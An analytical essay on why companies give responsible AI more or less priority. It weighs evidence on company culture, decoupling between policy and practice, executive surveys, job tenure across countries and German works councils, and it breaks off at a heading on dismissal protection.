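# Company culture and the priority given to responsible AI: country, industry, company size and resistance to change

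## What do responsible AI, prioritisation and company culture mean, and how are they measured?

Responsible AI (RAI) is the work of making AI systems fair, safe, private, transparent and accountable, together with the policies and job roles that support that work. Companies differ a good deal in how much of it they do, and practitioners (the people in a company who build, manage or review AI systems) often attribute the difference to company culture. They trace that culture to the industry, the size of the company and national employment norms, meaning a country's customs and laws on how long people stay in a job, how easily an employer can dismiss them and what say they have at work. They also describe culture as slow to change, even when leaders want it to change or circumstances require it. This is usually called cultural inertia.

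### Policy and priority

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, sell software that ranks job applicants. Their written AI policies are identical and require a fairness review before every release. Ten days before a launch, the reviewer at each company finds that the new version ranks qualified applicants over fifty too low. Alder's reviewer has the authority to hold the release and does so, delaying the launch by three weeks while engineers retrain the model. Birch's reviewer can only write to the product manager, who has a deadline to meet. The software ships on time, and the finding goes on a list for the next version.

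Prioritisation here means the staff, money, time and authority that RAI work gets when it competes with other goals, such as launching a product. Alder and Birch would look the same in a month without a launch. They also have the same policy, which does not establish whether a review or a release date takes precedence when the two conflict.

A company's willingness to delay a release is a good test of the priority it gives responsible AI (RAI), because delays are expensive. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, interviewed 25 product managers and surveyed 303 more about their use of generative AI. Some responsible practices, such as reviewing their own team's work or safeguarding private data, needed few resources, and managers could adopt them without encouragement from above. Audits and delayed releases needed organisational incentives. A company with conscientious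 staff may therefore review its work and protect private data but never audit its systems or delay a release. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 empirical studies and found more than 120 that mention RAI receiving lower priority than other AI development. Several of those studies describe leaders resisting RAI work that would cost money or delay a launch.

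Reuel, Connolly and colleagues (2025) note in *Responsible AI in the Global Context* that "responsible AI" has no universally accepted definition. For their survey, they told executives that it means designing, developing and deploying AI "with good intention", so as to empower employees and businesses and treat customers and society fairly. Few executives would be likely to reject so broad a definition. The researchers' more detailed working list starts from seven principles of a European Commission expert group, which cover reliability, privacy, human interaction, transparency, fairness, accountability, and social and environmental wellbeing. They add two further items: organisational governance, and leadership and culture.

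### Company culture

Company culture is the shared assumptions and habits from which employees learn what is normal, what is rewarded and what is punished. This definition draws largely on the work of Edgar Schein, an organisational psychologist at MIT. His paper *Organizational Culture* (1990) describes culture as something a group learns. As members deal with the problems of surviving in the outside world and working together, they find assumptions that work well enough, then teach them to newcomers as the correct way to perceive, think and feel.

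Schein distinguished three levels of culture. Artifacts are what a visitor can observe, such as the dress code or the annual report. In RAI they include the fairness box on a launch checklist, or an ethics board with its own web page. Artifacts are easy to find but hard to interpret; Alder and Birch, for example, both have the fairness box. Values are what people say they believe when asked, such as "we would never ship a model we knew to be unfair." The deepest level consists of basic assumptions, which people take for granted and rarely put into words. At Birch the assumption might be that launch dates are fixed and that problems get patched afterwards. No one there defends this assumption, because no one notices that they hold it. It may have begun as a deliberate choice in the early years, when shipping before a rival kept the company alive, and people may have stopped discussing it once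 it had worked often enough.

On this account, any group with a shared history can have a culture, so one company can contain several, and they can conflict. According to Schein, some organisations have no overarching culture because they lack a common history or because their members come and go too often. Employment norms may therefore influence whether a company has an overarching culture, since they affect how long colleagues stay together.

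Alder's reviewer might also hold the launch for reasons that have little to do with culture. One reason is the law. Banking and healthcare are regulated sectors, meaning their products and models had to satisfy a supervisor before there were any laws on AI. Banks practise model risk management, which means listing, independently testing and monitoring every model they use in decisions. If Alder were a bank, its reviewer could stop a launch because a supervisor expected someone to have that power. Incentives also affect the decision. The product manager at Birch may lose a bonus if the date slips, or Birch may be four months from running out of cash. A third factor is formal structure, such as a written veto or a reviewer who reports to the chief risk officer and not to the head of product.

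These causes are hard to separate because they influence one another. After ten years of use, a written veto becomes part of the culture too, because staff no longer question it. Executives who take launch dates for granted will tie bonuses to them. The clearest evidence for the effect of culture would come from companies under the same law, with similar finances and reporting lines, whose employees still behaved differently.

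### Decoupling

Sociologists call the gap at Birch between the written policy and the launch "decoupling". *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) offers an explanation of why such gaps are common and why they last. Organisations adopt many of their departments, programmes and procedures because society regards them as proper. Having them brings legitimacy and resources, whether or not they improve the work. But general procedures conflict with daily work, which is specific and under pressure to be efficient. Close inspection would only document this conflict, so managers leave the work to professionals out of their sight, keep goals vague and turn evaluation into a ceremony. In one of the paper's examples, hospitals treat patients but try to ignore information on cure rates.

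The theory predicts more or less what happens in the invented case. Meyer and Rowan wrote that organisations in the same industry come to look alike on paper, while their practice may vary a great deal. They also insisted that the good faith on display "is in no way fraudulent". Employees believe in the formal structure, and they work informally to keep things running behind it. This matters for measurement because an executive at Birch could describe the fairness policy with complete sincerity.

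*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) applied the theory to technology companies through 25 interviews, mostly with people whose job was or had been responsible AI. The interviewees met friendly colleagues and little open opposition, but ethics work that might stall a launch or take too long was at risk of going unaddressed. The paper also takes from later organisational research a distinction between two kinds of gap. In policy-practice decoupling, the daily work has little to do with the rule, as when Birch's teams skip the fairness review. In means-ends decoupling, people follow the rule, but it is only loosely tied to its intended outcome. For example, every model at Birch could get a fully documented review on time while older applicants were still ranked too low. Ali and colleagues think AI ethics is especially prone to means-ends decoupling because its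 results are hard to measure. This kind is also harder to detect from outside, because the company's records accurately show that it followed the rule.

### Interviews and maturity surveys

Researchers have mostly studied these topics through interviews. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews, with 27 participants on average, and 28 used surveys. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which a researcher observes and questions people as they work, and two used controlled experiments.

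Through interviews, researchers can learn who objected to a particular launch, who made the final decision and what happened to the person who objected. They can also discover causes they had not thought to ask about. Schein considered open-ended interviews a good way to learn a group's stated values, but thought that uncovering its underlying assumptions usually takes longer observation and the help of motivated insiders. Researchers cannot tell from a few dozen interviews how common any of this is, and it is hard to know who is missing. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 professionals to get their 25 interviews, and many of those who declined cited non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. Four of the 25 refused to be recorded. People who work on RAI are also well placed to notice when it is underfunded, but may be less able to judge whether security or accessibility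 teams fare any better. The geographic range is also narrow, as nine of the 161 studies included participants from Asia.

Surveys allow larger samples and put the same questions to everyone. Many use a maturity model, a scale that sorts organisations into levels according to how developed their processes are. Schein was sceptical of using questionnaires to study culture because whoever writes one must decide in advance which dimensions matter, and he doubted that surveys could measure something so abstract at all. One response is to let practitioners supply the dimensions. *Towards a Responsible AI Organizational Maturity Model* (2025), a framework published by Microsoft, draws 24 dimensions from interviews and design sessions with 90 RAI experts and groups them under organisational foundations, team approach and RAI practice. It is a first step towards a maturity model and does not rank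 companies.

Measurement is also difficult because somebody has to answer for the whole company. *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (2025), a case study by Stanford University and the luxury group LVMH, found that responsible AI practice varied by region and function, and that accountability for risk was inconsistent. A form filled in by one executive would reduce these differences to a single answer.

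### The Stanford and Accenture survey

The survey by Reuel and colleagues at Stanford and the consulting firm Accenture is among the largest on the subject. An outside firm collected 1,000 complete responses in February and March 2024 from senior executives with at least some insight into responsible AI decisions, at companies with annual revenue of about 500 million dollars or more. The researchers excluded companies that did not use AI, as well as those that saw no AI risks and expected no AI regulation. The paper is inconsistent about coverage, with 20 industries and 19 regions in the abstract but 19 industries and 20 countries in the methods section. The questionnaire lists 19 industries and 22 countries, so 19 is probably correct for industries, but the number of countries remains uncertain.

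Each company received two scores from 0 to 100. One, organisational maturity, measures how developed the company's RAI policies, roles and processes are. The executive picks a description for each of eight components, including the governance model, risk mitigation, monitoring, staff training and sponsorship by the chief executive or board. Each description is worth 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 points, and the score is the average. If Birch's executive chose the 75-point answer six times and the 50-point answer twice, Birch would score 68.75.

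Operational maturity is the percentage of relevant risk-reducing measures that the company has fully put into use. The executive selects the risks that are relevant to the company, then reports on specific measures against them, such as testing a model's performance across demographic groups. Each measure scores 100 if it is "fully operationalized" and 0 otherwise, and the company's score is the average. If Birch had 20 relevant measures, with eight fully in use and nine being rolled out, it would score 40.

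The same cut-offs turn both scores into five levels. The results across all companies were as follows.

| Level | Score | Organisational maturity | Operational maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 0 to 12.5 | 0.0% | 9.3% |
| Assessing | 12.5 to 37.5 | 2.7% | 43.3% |
| Determined | 37.5 to 62.5 | 25.0% | 40.6% |
| Managed | 62.5 to 87.5 | 63.4% | 6.0% |
| Optimized | 87.5 to 100 | 8.9% | 0.8% |

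About 9% of companies reached the top level on organisation and 0.8% on operation, and none reached it on both. Reuel and colleagues interpret this as a gap between planning and execution, which fits the theory of decoupling, and warn that companies may look better prepared than they are. But some of the gap comes from how the scores are calculated. A company that is still rolling out its RAI risk management framework gets 75 points for it on the organisational score, whereas a company still rolling out a bias test gets zero for it on the operational score. It is believable that companies are further ahead on organisation than on operation, but the size of the gap is less reliable.

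Another problem is that the questionnaire counts a measure as "fully operationalized" if the company requires it for all relevant AI systems. Birch requires a fairness review for every release, so its executive could honestly claim full marks for that measure, and so could Alder's. But neither score shows who prevailed the last time a review threatened a launch. The questionnaire also asked what share of the AI budget goes to RAI, which is closer to prioritisation as defined here, but the answer isn't counted in either score.

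The model covers culture thinly, with only two components under "leadership and culture". These are sponsorship and training, which in Schein's terms are artifacts and stated values. Both count towards the organisational score, so a high score is not independent evidence that culture produces good RAI processes. The executives' answers were very favourable. Some 79% of them said that their chief executive or board takes full responsibility for RAI, and none reported a lack of active involvement. Only 13.4% said that people in their organisation see RAI as slowing down time to market. Interview studies give nearly the opposite impression. Executives may not hear about the disputes that reviewers handle, and reviewers may remember the ones they lost, so neither account can safely be treated as typical.

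Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that self-report surveys tend to attract positive answers, and that theirs is exposed to social-desirability bias (the wish to give the respectable answer) and to biases in who was approached and who agreed to take part. They used anonymity, indirect questions and reverse-coded items to limit bias, and they urge caution in extrapolating from the sample, which contains no start-ups or other small firms because of its revenue floor. They also warn that respondents' cultural background may influence their answers, which matters for any comparison of scores between countries.

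## Where does the claim that culture matters come from, and how good is the evidence?

All of the claims about culture introduced above come from one small interview study. For *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024) asked practitioners why their companies had put more resources into responsible AI. They concluded that national norms, industry and company size all affect a company's culture, and that culture may be hard to change. These claims are plausible, but very few people made them, and the much larger body of research on responsible AI in industry mostly addresses other questions.

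### The sixteen interviews

Many earlier studies had looked for obstacles to RAI work, but Wang and colleagues wanted to learn from cases where it had won support. They looked for people who had worked at a company whose algorithms raised RAI concerns and who had some insight into, or control over, how the company set its priorities. They recruited through personal contacts, posts on Twitter, LinkedIn and Slack, and snowball sampling, in which participants suggest others to interview. Between July and September 2023, they interviewed 16 people from 13 companies for 30 to 60 minutes each. Ten were scientists or engineers, four were managers or executives, and two worked on products. Half worked at companies with more than 50,000 employees, and four worked at companies with 10 to 100.

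Wang coded all 16 interviews, which means attaching a short descriptive label to each point of interest, and Datta coded the six richest ones as well. Together they had 967 distinct codes. Over five rounds the researchers grouped these into 15 sub-themes and then six themes:

- external cues, meaning publicity, public awareness and customers
- regulatory pressure
- broad organisational factors, such as how a company is funded and whether it is profitable yet
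- relevance to the company's success
- culture and individuals
- the effort that RAI work takes

Culture is therefore half of one theme out of six. The themes are not listed in order of importance, but Wang and colleagues write that participants frequently cited external cues and regulation as the most powerful motives. All 16 participants mentioned the fear of bad publicity, nearly all mentioned legal compliance, and 13 mentioned customers. Ten said that RAI ultimately comes second to a useful product and financial success. The specific claims about culture rest on much less evidence, as the table shows. The paper labels its participants P1 to P16.

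| Claim | Who made it | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| Where people rarely change jobs, they identify with the company and its ethics | P10 | Electronics, over 50,000 staff |
| The slower pace of finance leaves room for RAI | P13 | Finance, over 50,000 staff |
| A large company can afford to train its existing staff in RAI | P9 | Finance, over 50,000 staff |
| Culture is the company's "DNA" | P1, P7, P10, P14 | Healthcare, hiring and software firms with 10 to 100 staff each; electronics, over 50,000 staff |

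That makes seven mentions by six people. The claims about country, industry and size each come from one person, and all three worked at companies with more than 50,000 employees. The slow pace at P13's company might come from being in finance or from its size, and one interview cannot separate the two. P9 and P13 might be colleagues, since the 16 participants came from only 13 companies.

The "DNA" remarks came mostly from small firms, although talk of an ingrained culture might be expected more from old and very large organisations. Three of the four participants at firms with 10 to 100 employees used the word, compared with one of the twelve elsewhere. These numbers are too small to support a theory about why the remarks came from small firms, but they give little reason to apply them to a company of 50,000. That "DNA" implies "hard to change" is also the researchers' own inference, which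 they word cautiously.

The other ten participants did not necessarily disagree, though, because the interview guide had no question about culture. Its questions covered what made RAI a priority, who had the power to act, and how priorities had changed with the economy and the size of the company, and most of the questions in practice were follow-ups to earlier answers. Participants who raised job tenure in that setting probably thought it mattered, but the others may just have been talking about something else.

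### What an interview study can establish

A study like this can show that somebody has experienced a mechanism. P13, who could see how a large financial company decides what to work on, reported that a slower pace helped. That is a good reason to take the idea seriously and look for evidence of it elsewhere.

But the study cannot establish how common the mechanism is. Even if the 16 participants were a random sample of practitioners, one mention among them would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with about 0.2% to 30% of practitioners making the same claim, and four mentions with 7% to 52%. The sample was not random, because the researchers recruited partly from their own networks. Two of the three researchers also worked for Arthur, a company in the RAI business, as they disclose. People who answer a call for interviews about responsible AI are likely to care about it more than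 their colleagues do.

The interviews also cannot establish how strong the mechanism is. They don't show whether P13's slower pace has the same effect as adding one reviewer or fifty, or whether it would last after a competitor's successful launch. The claims are also comparisons, and most employees know only a few employers well. P9 contrasted a large company with start-ups, but a fair test would ask people at both the same questions about similar products.

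Participants can also be wrong about causes. An engineer at Alder, the invented company that held back its launch, might credit a careful culture for the reviewer's veto, which actually dates from a lawsuit the engineer never heard about. Participants can also make the opposite mistake and overlook culture. They remember a newspaper story about a biased model and the meeting that followed it, but culture is there every day, and if Schein is right, people seldom notice its deepest assumptions. The fact that 16 people named publicity and one named national norms is therefore weak evidence that publicity has the larger effect, and better evidence that publicity is easier to recall.

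### The wider literature

A review of 161 studies by Deng and colleagues is another possible source of support. They began with 45 papers they already knew, searched computer science and other databases, and followed citations in both directions until they found nothing new. They included only peer-reviewed studies involving industry practitioners, published up to August 2025. Wang and colleagues' paper is one of the 161, so the review is not fully independent of it. All of the reviewers had also published studies that qualified for inclusion, so they know the subject well but are hardly detached from it.

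Their most robust finding is that companies give RAI low priority. More than 120 of the papers, from 2019 to 2025, report this, and because they come from different research teams studying different companies, the finding is about as solid as anything in this field. However, a complaint found nearly everywhere does not explain why Alder gives RAI more priority than Birch. To explain that, researchers have to compare companies that differ. Deng and colleagues conclude from these papers that the general cause is a profit-driven and fast-paced industry, which has at least as much to do with money and competition as with culture.

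The review discusses culture directly, but in a passage about awareness. Deng and colleagues define awareness as recognising that RAI exists and matters to the organisation, and distinguish it from how much people value RAI when it competes with speed or accuracy. They list local cultural norms among the influences on awareness, alongside regulation, company policy and demographic factors. Practitioners in one country might therefore talk about fairness more readily than those in another, even if their employers give it no more staff or time. Deng and colleagues warn that people who are aware of RAI often don't prioritise it in their daily work.

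Most of the studies used interviews, so the literature as a whole has the limits just described. Another fifty interview studies would make it more certain that the complaint is widespread, but they would not measure what causes it. The shortage of participants from Asia is a serious gap for any claim about national employment norms, because several Asian countries are obvious places to test one. The American share is uncertain. The review reports 130 studies with participants from the United States, or about 80%, in one place and a share of 38.42% in another. The lower figure may use a different denominator, but the paper does not explain the difference.

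### Surveys that measure climate and practice

Few statistical studies measure culture and relate it to RAI practice. The closest ones measure a narrower concept, organisational climate, which is what employees think their organisation expects of them, judging by its policies, routines and rewards. Climate is easier to observe than Schein's basic assumptions, and people can report on it in a questionnaire.

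In *From Regulation to Engineering*, Ayalon, Toch and colleagues (2026) studied the climate around privacy, which is one part of RAI. They surveyed 156 software developers in the United States between March and June 2020, about six years before the paper was published. To measure climate, they adapted a workplace safety questionnaire, asking, for example, whether management was sincere about protecting users' data. They also measured the developers' own attitudes to privacy, how often they used certain privacy practices, and how important they felt the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, had been.

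The researchers then fitted a structural equation model, which estimates several relationships at once. Its standardised coefficients show how many standard deviations higher or lower one measure tends to be when another is one standard deviation higher and the rest of the model is held constant.

| Relationship | Coefficient | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Climate to practices, directly | 0.019 | No (p = 0.891) |
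| Climate to attitudes | 0.414 | Yes |
| Attitudes to practices | 0.353 | Yes |
| Importance of the GDPR to climate | 0.456 | Yes |
| Importance of the GDPR to practices, directly | 0.695 | Yes |

Climate had no detectable direct link with practice, but it did have an indirect one. Developers in a more supportive climate held more favourable attitudes, and developers with those attitudes reported more privacy work. Multiplying the two coefficients gives an indirect link of about 0.15, which is small compared with 0.695 for the GDPR.

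The measures do not justify concluding that law matters nearly five times as much as culture. The GDPR scale recorded how important developers felt the law was, but some of its statements were about their workplace. One of them, "Since the GDPR, privacy issues are more frequently discussed at my work", could also describe a privacy climate. Another was about collecting less personal information, which is itself a privacy practice. This overlap would inflate the link between the GDPR and practice and could reduce the measured effect of climate. Ayalon had found a direct link between climate and practice in an earlier study whose model left out the law. Where a company operated, which affects its actual legal exposure, was not a significant predictor of practice, and neither was its size, so the researchers removed both from the final model.

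They also removed a question on whether developers collected as much personal data as possible in case it was useful later. They had a statistical reason, since the question described behaviour that works against privacy and fitted poorly with the other items. But it was probably the closest the survey came to measuring prioritisation, because a company that wants data for future products gives something up by not collecting it. Some 43% of the developers reported doing this, and 79% agreed that management was sincere about using data only for purposes that users had approved.

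Ayalon and colleagues also describe a survey with a contrasting finding about the role of law. Prybylo and others surveyed 362 software team members in 23 countries and found that privacy practices were more closely related to organisational culture than to regional regulation. They also found that developers at companies with a chief privacy officer had more confidence in the company's privacy measures, but having an officer did not correlate with privacy outcomes. This fits the theory of decoupling rather well, and it is a reason not to use employees' confidence as a measure of what a company does.

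The closest figures for AI itself come from Smith and colleagues, who asked 303 survey respondents which of four conditions existed at their workplace and which of eight responsible practices they had adopted. Leadership commitment is the condition nearest to culture. After controlling for company size and industry, the researchers found that leadership commitment raised the odds of each practice by a factor of 1.94 to 4.42, written principles by 1.83 to 7.06, and a policy on generative AI by 2.20 to 14.44.

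The highest odds ratio, 14.44, is for adversarial testing, in which staff deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The paper describes the practice as "up to fourteen times more likely", which overstates the increase because odds are different from probability. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. If 5% of respondents without a policy did adversarial testing, their odds would be 0.05 divided by 0.95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 14.44 gives odds of 0.76, or a probability of 43%, which is a large increase but less than ninefold. The estimate is also likely to be imprecise, as only about 43 people in the sample had done any adversarial testing.

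### When one person rates both

In both surveys the same person described the workplace and the practices, which can produce a correlation where no causal link exists. For example, two employees of Birch, the invented company that shipped on time, could give very different answers. One likes working there, took the ethics training and remembers the chief executive's speech about fairness, and so reports committed leaders and several responsible practices. The other is bored and looking for a new job, and reports neither. Their answers would look like evidence that committed leadership goes with responsible practice, even though both employees work for the same leaders under the same policy.

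Even if culture and practice are unrelated, a respondent's general opinion of the employer can make the two ratings correlate. If that opinion accounts for 30% of the variation in each rating, the correlation will be 0.30, not far below the links of 0.35 and 0.41 that Ayalon and colleagues found. Knowledge can also raise the correlation, since people who work on RAI are more likely both to know that a policy exists and to have run a test. Causation may also run backwards, if people who have carried out an audit come to believe that their leaders care.

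The published links may still be real, and could even be stronger than reported, because careless answers weaken correlations. Both teams acknowledge relying on self-reports, and Ayalon and colleagues add that a survey taken at a single time limits conclusions about cause.

The usual remedy is to get the two measurements from different sources. At Birch, a group of engineers could rate the climate while a researcher counted how many fairness findings had delayed a launch, using a year of release records. Repeating this at many companies, and again a few years later, would show whether a change in climate came before a change in practice. Deng and colleagues call for more long-term research and more direct observation inside companies, and they say the main difficulty is getting access.

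## Do national employment norms make companies take responsible AI more seriously?

Some employment norms probably help, but there is little evidence that staying in the same job for a long time does. That claim rests on a remark by P10, a practitioner interviewed by Wang and colleagues, whose employer was based outside the United States. The case is stronger for rights to a say at work and protection from dismissal, because they are enforceable and it is easier to see how they would help someone who objects to an AI system. Their main weakness is that they protect employees, who are often not the people an AI system harms.

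### P10's argument

P10 said that people in the country, which the paper does not name, don't change jobs, and that in practice "their personality does get connected" with the company. The rest of the argument survives only in the researchers' paraphrase. In full, it runs as follows:

1. People in this country rarely change jobs.
2. Because they stay so long, they come to identify with their employer.
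3. Because they identify with it, its conduct becomes a matter of their own morality.
4. They therefore prioritise ethics, including RAI.

On this account, an employee who would be ashamed to turn down qualified older applicants would be just as ashamed if the company sold software that did so. P10 also said that ethics work may take time now but save time later, an idea sometimes called "ethical debt". Someone who expects to be at the company in ten years has more reason to avoid that debt than someone who plans to leave in two.

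Even if all this is true of individual employees, the company still has to give them staff, time and authority. P10's other remarks suggest that more than shared morality was involved. P10 mentioned fines in the billions, and said that one person who wants RAI work done can be enough to make it happen if that person is powerful or the company is hierarchical. P10 was also among the ten participants who ranked RAI below the product and financial success. So P10's account is compatible with a company where many employees care about ethics but the launch date usually takes priority.

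### How long people stay in a job

Job tenure differs between countries, but by less than the headline figures imply. Mean tenure in Japan was 12.7 years in 2025, according to the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's wage survey. In Germany it was 10.0 years in 2024, according to *Length of service by sex and age group* (2026), an international compilation by JILPT, a Japanese labour research institute. The American figure is a median of 4.1 years, from the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Median tenure with current employer was 4.1 years in January 2026* (2026). The last column of the table uses JILPT's *Composition of employees by length of service* (2026).

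| Country | Time with current employer | Share with ten years or more, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 12.7 years (mean, 2025) | 46.6% |
| Germany | 10.0 years (mean, 2024) | 36.8% |
| United States | 4.1 years (median, January 2026) | 26.3% |

A few very long careers raise a mean but not a median, so comparing Japan's mean tenure with the US median does not show that Japanese employees stay three times as long as Americans. If five people have been in their jobs for 1, 2, 4, 10 and 28 years, the median is 4 years and the mean is 9. The Japanese figures also leave out part-timers, whose mean tenure was only 6.5 years in 2025.

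The shares in the last column are easier to compare, and the gap between Germany and the United States is about ten percentage points. The gap is similar among workers aged 25 and over. In Germany, 41.7% of them had at least ten years' service in 2023, according to *Quality of employment Duration of employment at current employer* from Destatis, the German statistical office. In the United States, 30% did in January 2026, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *30 percent of workers age 25 and over had been with employer* (2026).

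Even in Germany, most people change employers. IAB (2026), the research institute of the country's Federal Employment Agency, followed people born between 1957 and 1974 from age 35 to 49. On average, 38% had one employer in that period, 23% had two, 29% had three to five, and 9% had six or more. These proportions were nearly the same for the oldest and youngest birth cohorts, so a job for life was not the norm for the older generation either.

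Japan comes closer to P10's description. Kambayashi and Kato (2026), in *Long-term Employment in Japan*, found that prime-age workers with at least five years' service stayed with their employers at high rates, even during the two largest postwar recessions. Young people entering the workforce have become less settled, but most still move into long-term employment as they get older.

National averages may not describe the people who build AI. Professionals in Germany tend to have rather short tenures, according to Destatis, and a machine-learning engineer with several job offers may change jobs much more often than the average employee. P10's argument depends on long tenure among the people who decide whether an AI product ships, and none of these statistics measure that group separately.

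### Identifying with an employer

People can stay with a company without identifying with it, for example because of a pension, pay that rises with seniority, or a lack of other jobs. EconoTimes' *Median U.S. Job Tenure Rebounds to 4.1 Years in January 2026* (2026) reports that median US job tenure rose from 3.9 years in January 2024 to 4.1 years in January 2026, the first increase between surveys since 2012. It also reports that average rates of hiring and quitting were lower in 2025. The increase in tenure is more likely due to a weaker job market than to employees feeling more attached to their employers.

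Even if long service does lead people to identify with their company, experiencing its successes and failures as their own, this could motivate them to protect the company when it behaves badly as well as to make it behave well.

Organisational psychologists call the second possibility unethical pro-organisational behaviour, meaning unethical acts that employees commit to benefit their organisation. In *Unethical Behavior in the Name of the Company* (2010), Umphress, Bingham and Mitchell asked employees about acts such as misrepresenting the truth to make the organisation look good, or concealing damaging information from the public. In two field studies, people who identified strongly with their organisation were more likely to do such things if they also believed strongly in returning favours. These employees may see the misconduct as a way to return a good employer's favours, and a career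 for life is a large favour to return.

*Relaxing Moral Reasoning to Win* (Chen, Chen and Sheldon, 2016) reports a more direct link, based on three studies in China and the United States. Employees who identified more with their organisation engaged in more of this behaviour, partly through moral disengagement, which means finding reasons why the usual moral rules don't apply. The link was stronger among employees who thought their industry was highly competitive. One of the studies was an experiment with written scenarios, which provides some evidence that the link is causal, although people may act differently in a real job.

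Something similar could happen at Birch, although these studies are not about AI. An engineer devoted to Birch might leave the finding about older applicants out of the notes for customers, telling themselves that losing a contract would put colleagues out of work. An engineer who didn't much care about Birch would have less reason to hide the finding, but perhaps also less reason to fix the problem.

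The third step of P10's argument is therefore the weakest. Employees who identify with their company may care more about what it does, but how they act on that probably depends on what the company already treats as normal. A loyal employee might take pride in a three-week delay at Alder, where reviewers can hold a release, but in meeting the deadline at Birch.

The record of the Japanese carmaker Daihatsu, which Toyota owns, is hard to reconcile with P10. Long-term employment in Japan is best established at large manufacturers like Daihatsu. In December 2023, an independent committee appointed by the company reported 174 irregularities in safety and certification tests, in addition to those Daihatsu had admitted earlier that year. The oldest dated from 1989. In some tests, staff had used a timer to set off an airbag that the car's own system should have triggered. The committee attributed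 much of this to extremely tight and inflexible development schedules, and it blamed senior managers more than the employees who had falsified the tests.

If staying for decades reliably made employees treat their company's conduct as a matter of personal morality, falsified safety tests should have been hard to sustain for so long. Long service may even have helped the practice survive. If experienced colleagues teach newcomers how to get a car through its tests on schedule, they will pass on the shortcuts too. Still, one scandal does not establish that long tenure causes misconduct, and companies with high turnover also cheat.

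### Speaking up when it is hard to leave

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that when an organisation gets worse, its members can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice. Loyalty makes people slower to leave and more likely to try voice. This seems to favour P10, since employees who cannot easily go elsewhere have more reason to fix problems where they are.

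But Hirschman also argued that voice is more effective when people can credibly threaten to leave. If Birch's fairness reviewer could find another job within a month, the product manager would have to consider that they might leave. In a labour market where companies rarely hire experienced people from outside, the reviewer lacks this leverage. Objecting is also riskier, because the reviewer may have to work with the same managers for another twenty years. Low mobility can therefore lead to more voice or more silence, depending on how the company treats people who speak up.

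Ali and colleagues found that employees of technology companies take on great personal risk when they raise ethics issues, especially if they come from marginalised backgrounds. RAI specialists may also find it harder to get away from a bad manager. P11, another participant in Wang and colleagues' study, pointed out that most engineers can switch teams, but a company often has only one RAI team, so the specialist has to put up with the manager or leave the company.

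P5 observed in the same study that these specialists take their knowledge with them when they leave. This suggests a better argument for long tenure than P10's. A reviewer who has been at Alder for eight years may remember that an earlier model ranked older applicants too low, know which training data caused it, and be on good terms with the engineer who can fix it. The reviewer doesn't have to identify with Alder for this to happen, but the company does have to keep its reviewers, which it can do in any country by treating them well.

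### Works councils

German employment law gives employees a say whether or not they can threaten to leave. In workplaces with at least five eligible employees, staff can elect a works council to represent them to management. Its members usually serve for four years and do council work on company time, with full pay. Separately, German law requires large companies to give employees seats on their supervisory boards.

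The Works Constitution Act gives councils several rights over technology. The most important is that an employer needs the council's agreement before introducing a system that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board decides. Amendments in 2021 added rules on AI. Employers must inform the council when they plan to use AI in work processes, and the council can bring in an outside expert to assess it. If an employer uses AI to draw up guidelines for selecting staff, the council has the same rights as it has over guidelines that people write.

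For AI that employers use on their own staff, these rights come close to prioritisation as defined here, because a works council can hold up a system until management deals with its concerns. But the rights depend on what a system does to employees. In January 2024, the Hamburg labour court rejected a works council's attempt to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through their own browser accounts. The court found that the tool did not let the employer monitor staff, because the employer could not see what they did in those accounts.

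The law also gives councils much less say over the products a company sells. If Alder were German, its works council would have no special right to decide how its software ranked applicants at other companies. A German customer's council could object to using the software, but its main duty would be to the customer's existing staff, and applicants the software ranks too low may never be hired. Strong employee representation did not stop Volkswagen from fitting diesel cars with software to cheat emissions tests, and it was not designed to. The company had one of the most powerful works councils in Germany at the time.

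Works councils could also influence companies that don't have one, by making it seem normal for employees to take part in decisions. Sloane and Zakrzewski (2022) argue this in *German AI Start-Ups and "AI Ethics"*, based on 64 interviews. About two-thirds of the interviewees were founders or co-founders, 30% were employees, and the rest worked for start-up associations or accelerators. The start-ups' staff were not unionised, and the paper notes that works councils are in decline and less common in owner-managed firms. Yet the interviewees' idea of ethics often included *Mitbestimmung* (co-determination), the German tradition of employees sharing in company decisions. The paper traces this tradition from the medieval guilds through the works council laws of 1920 and 1952.

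Their most detailed example is a start-up that used computer vision to improve industrial production. Its employees wanted a say in which clients it accepted, and especially the right to refuse military work. Management set up an ethics council of an employee, a student and a doctoral candidate who was not on the payroll. The council surveyed the staff about their concerns and turned the answers into a spreadsheet. Employees entered an ethics score for each new client or project, and the company compared the average with fixed thresholds. It accepted projects with low scores, discussed those just above the threshold with the ethics council, and rejected extreme cases.

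The procedure was more than a statement of values, because it could lead the company to lose a customer. But it was far weaker than a works council, because no law required it and the founders still effectively made each decision. Averaging could also hide a serious objection. If nine employees scored a project 1 and the tenth, who understood its military uses, scored it 10, the average would be only 1.9.

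The founder had the procedure because the start-up relied on young people who would accept lower pay, so it had to offer an environment they liked. The founder listed "real participation" as part of that environment, along with free beer and cereal. Sloane and Zakrzewski found more generally that technical staff were scarce and choosy about where they worked, and that founders gave them a say partly to attract and keep them. These employees had influence because they could work elsewhere, which is nearly the opposite of P10's explanation.

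The study cannot show how much the German tradition added, because it has no comparison group in another country and employees elsewhere have also objected to military work. In 2018, for example, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and the company decided not to renew it. Sloane and Zakrzewski also acknowledge that their sample probably favours start-ups that were already thinking about ethics, and that the pandemic prevented them from observing any of this in person. Their evidence shows that some German founders understand ethics as employee participation, but not that German start-ups give RAI more priority than start-ups elsewhere.

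### Protection from dismissal and retaliation

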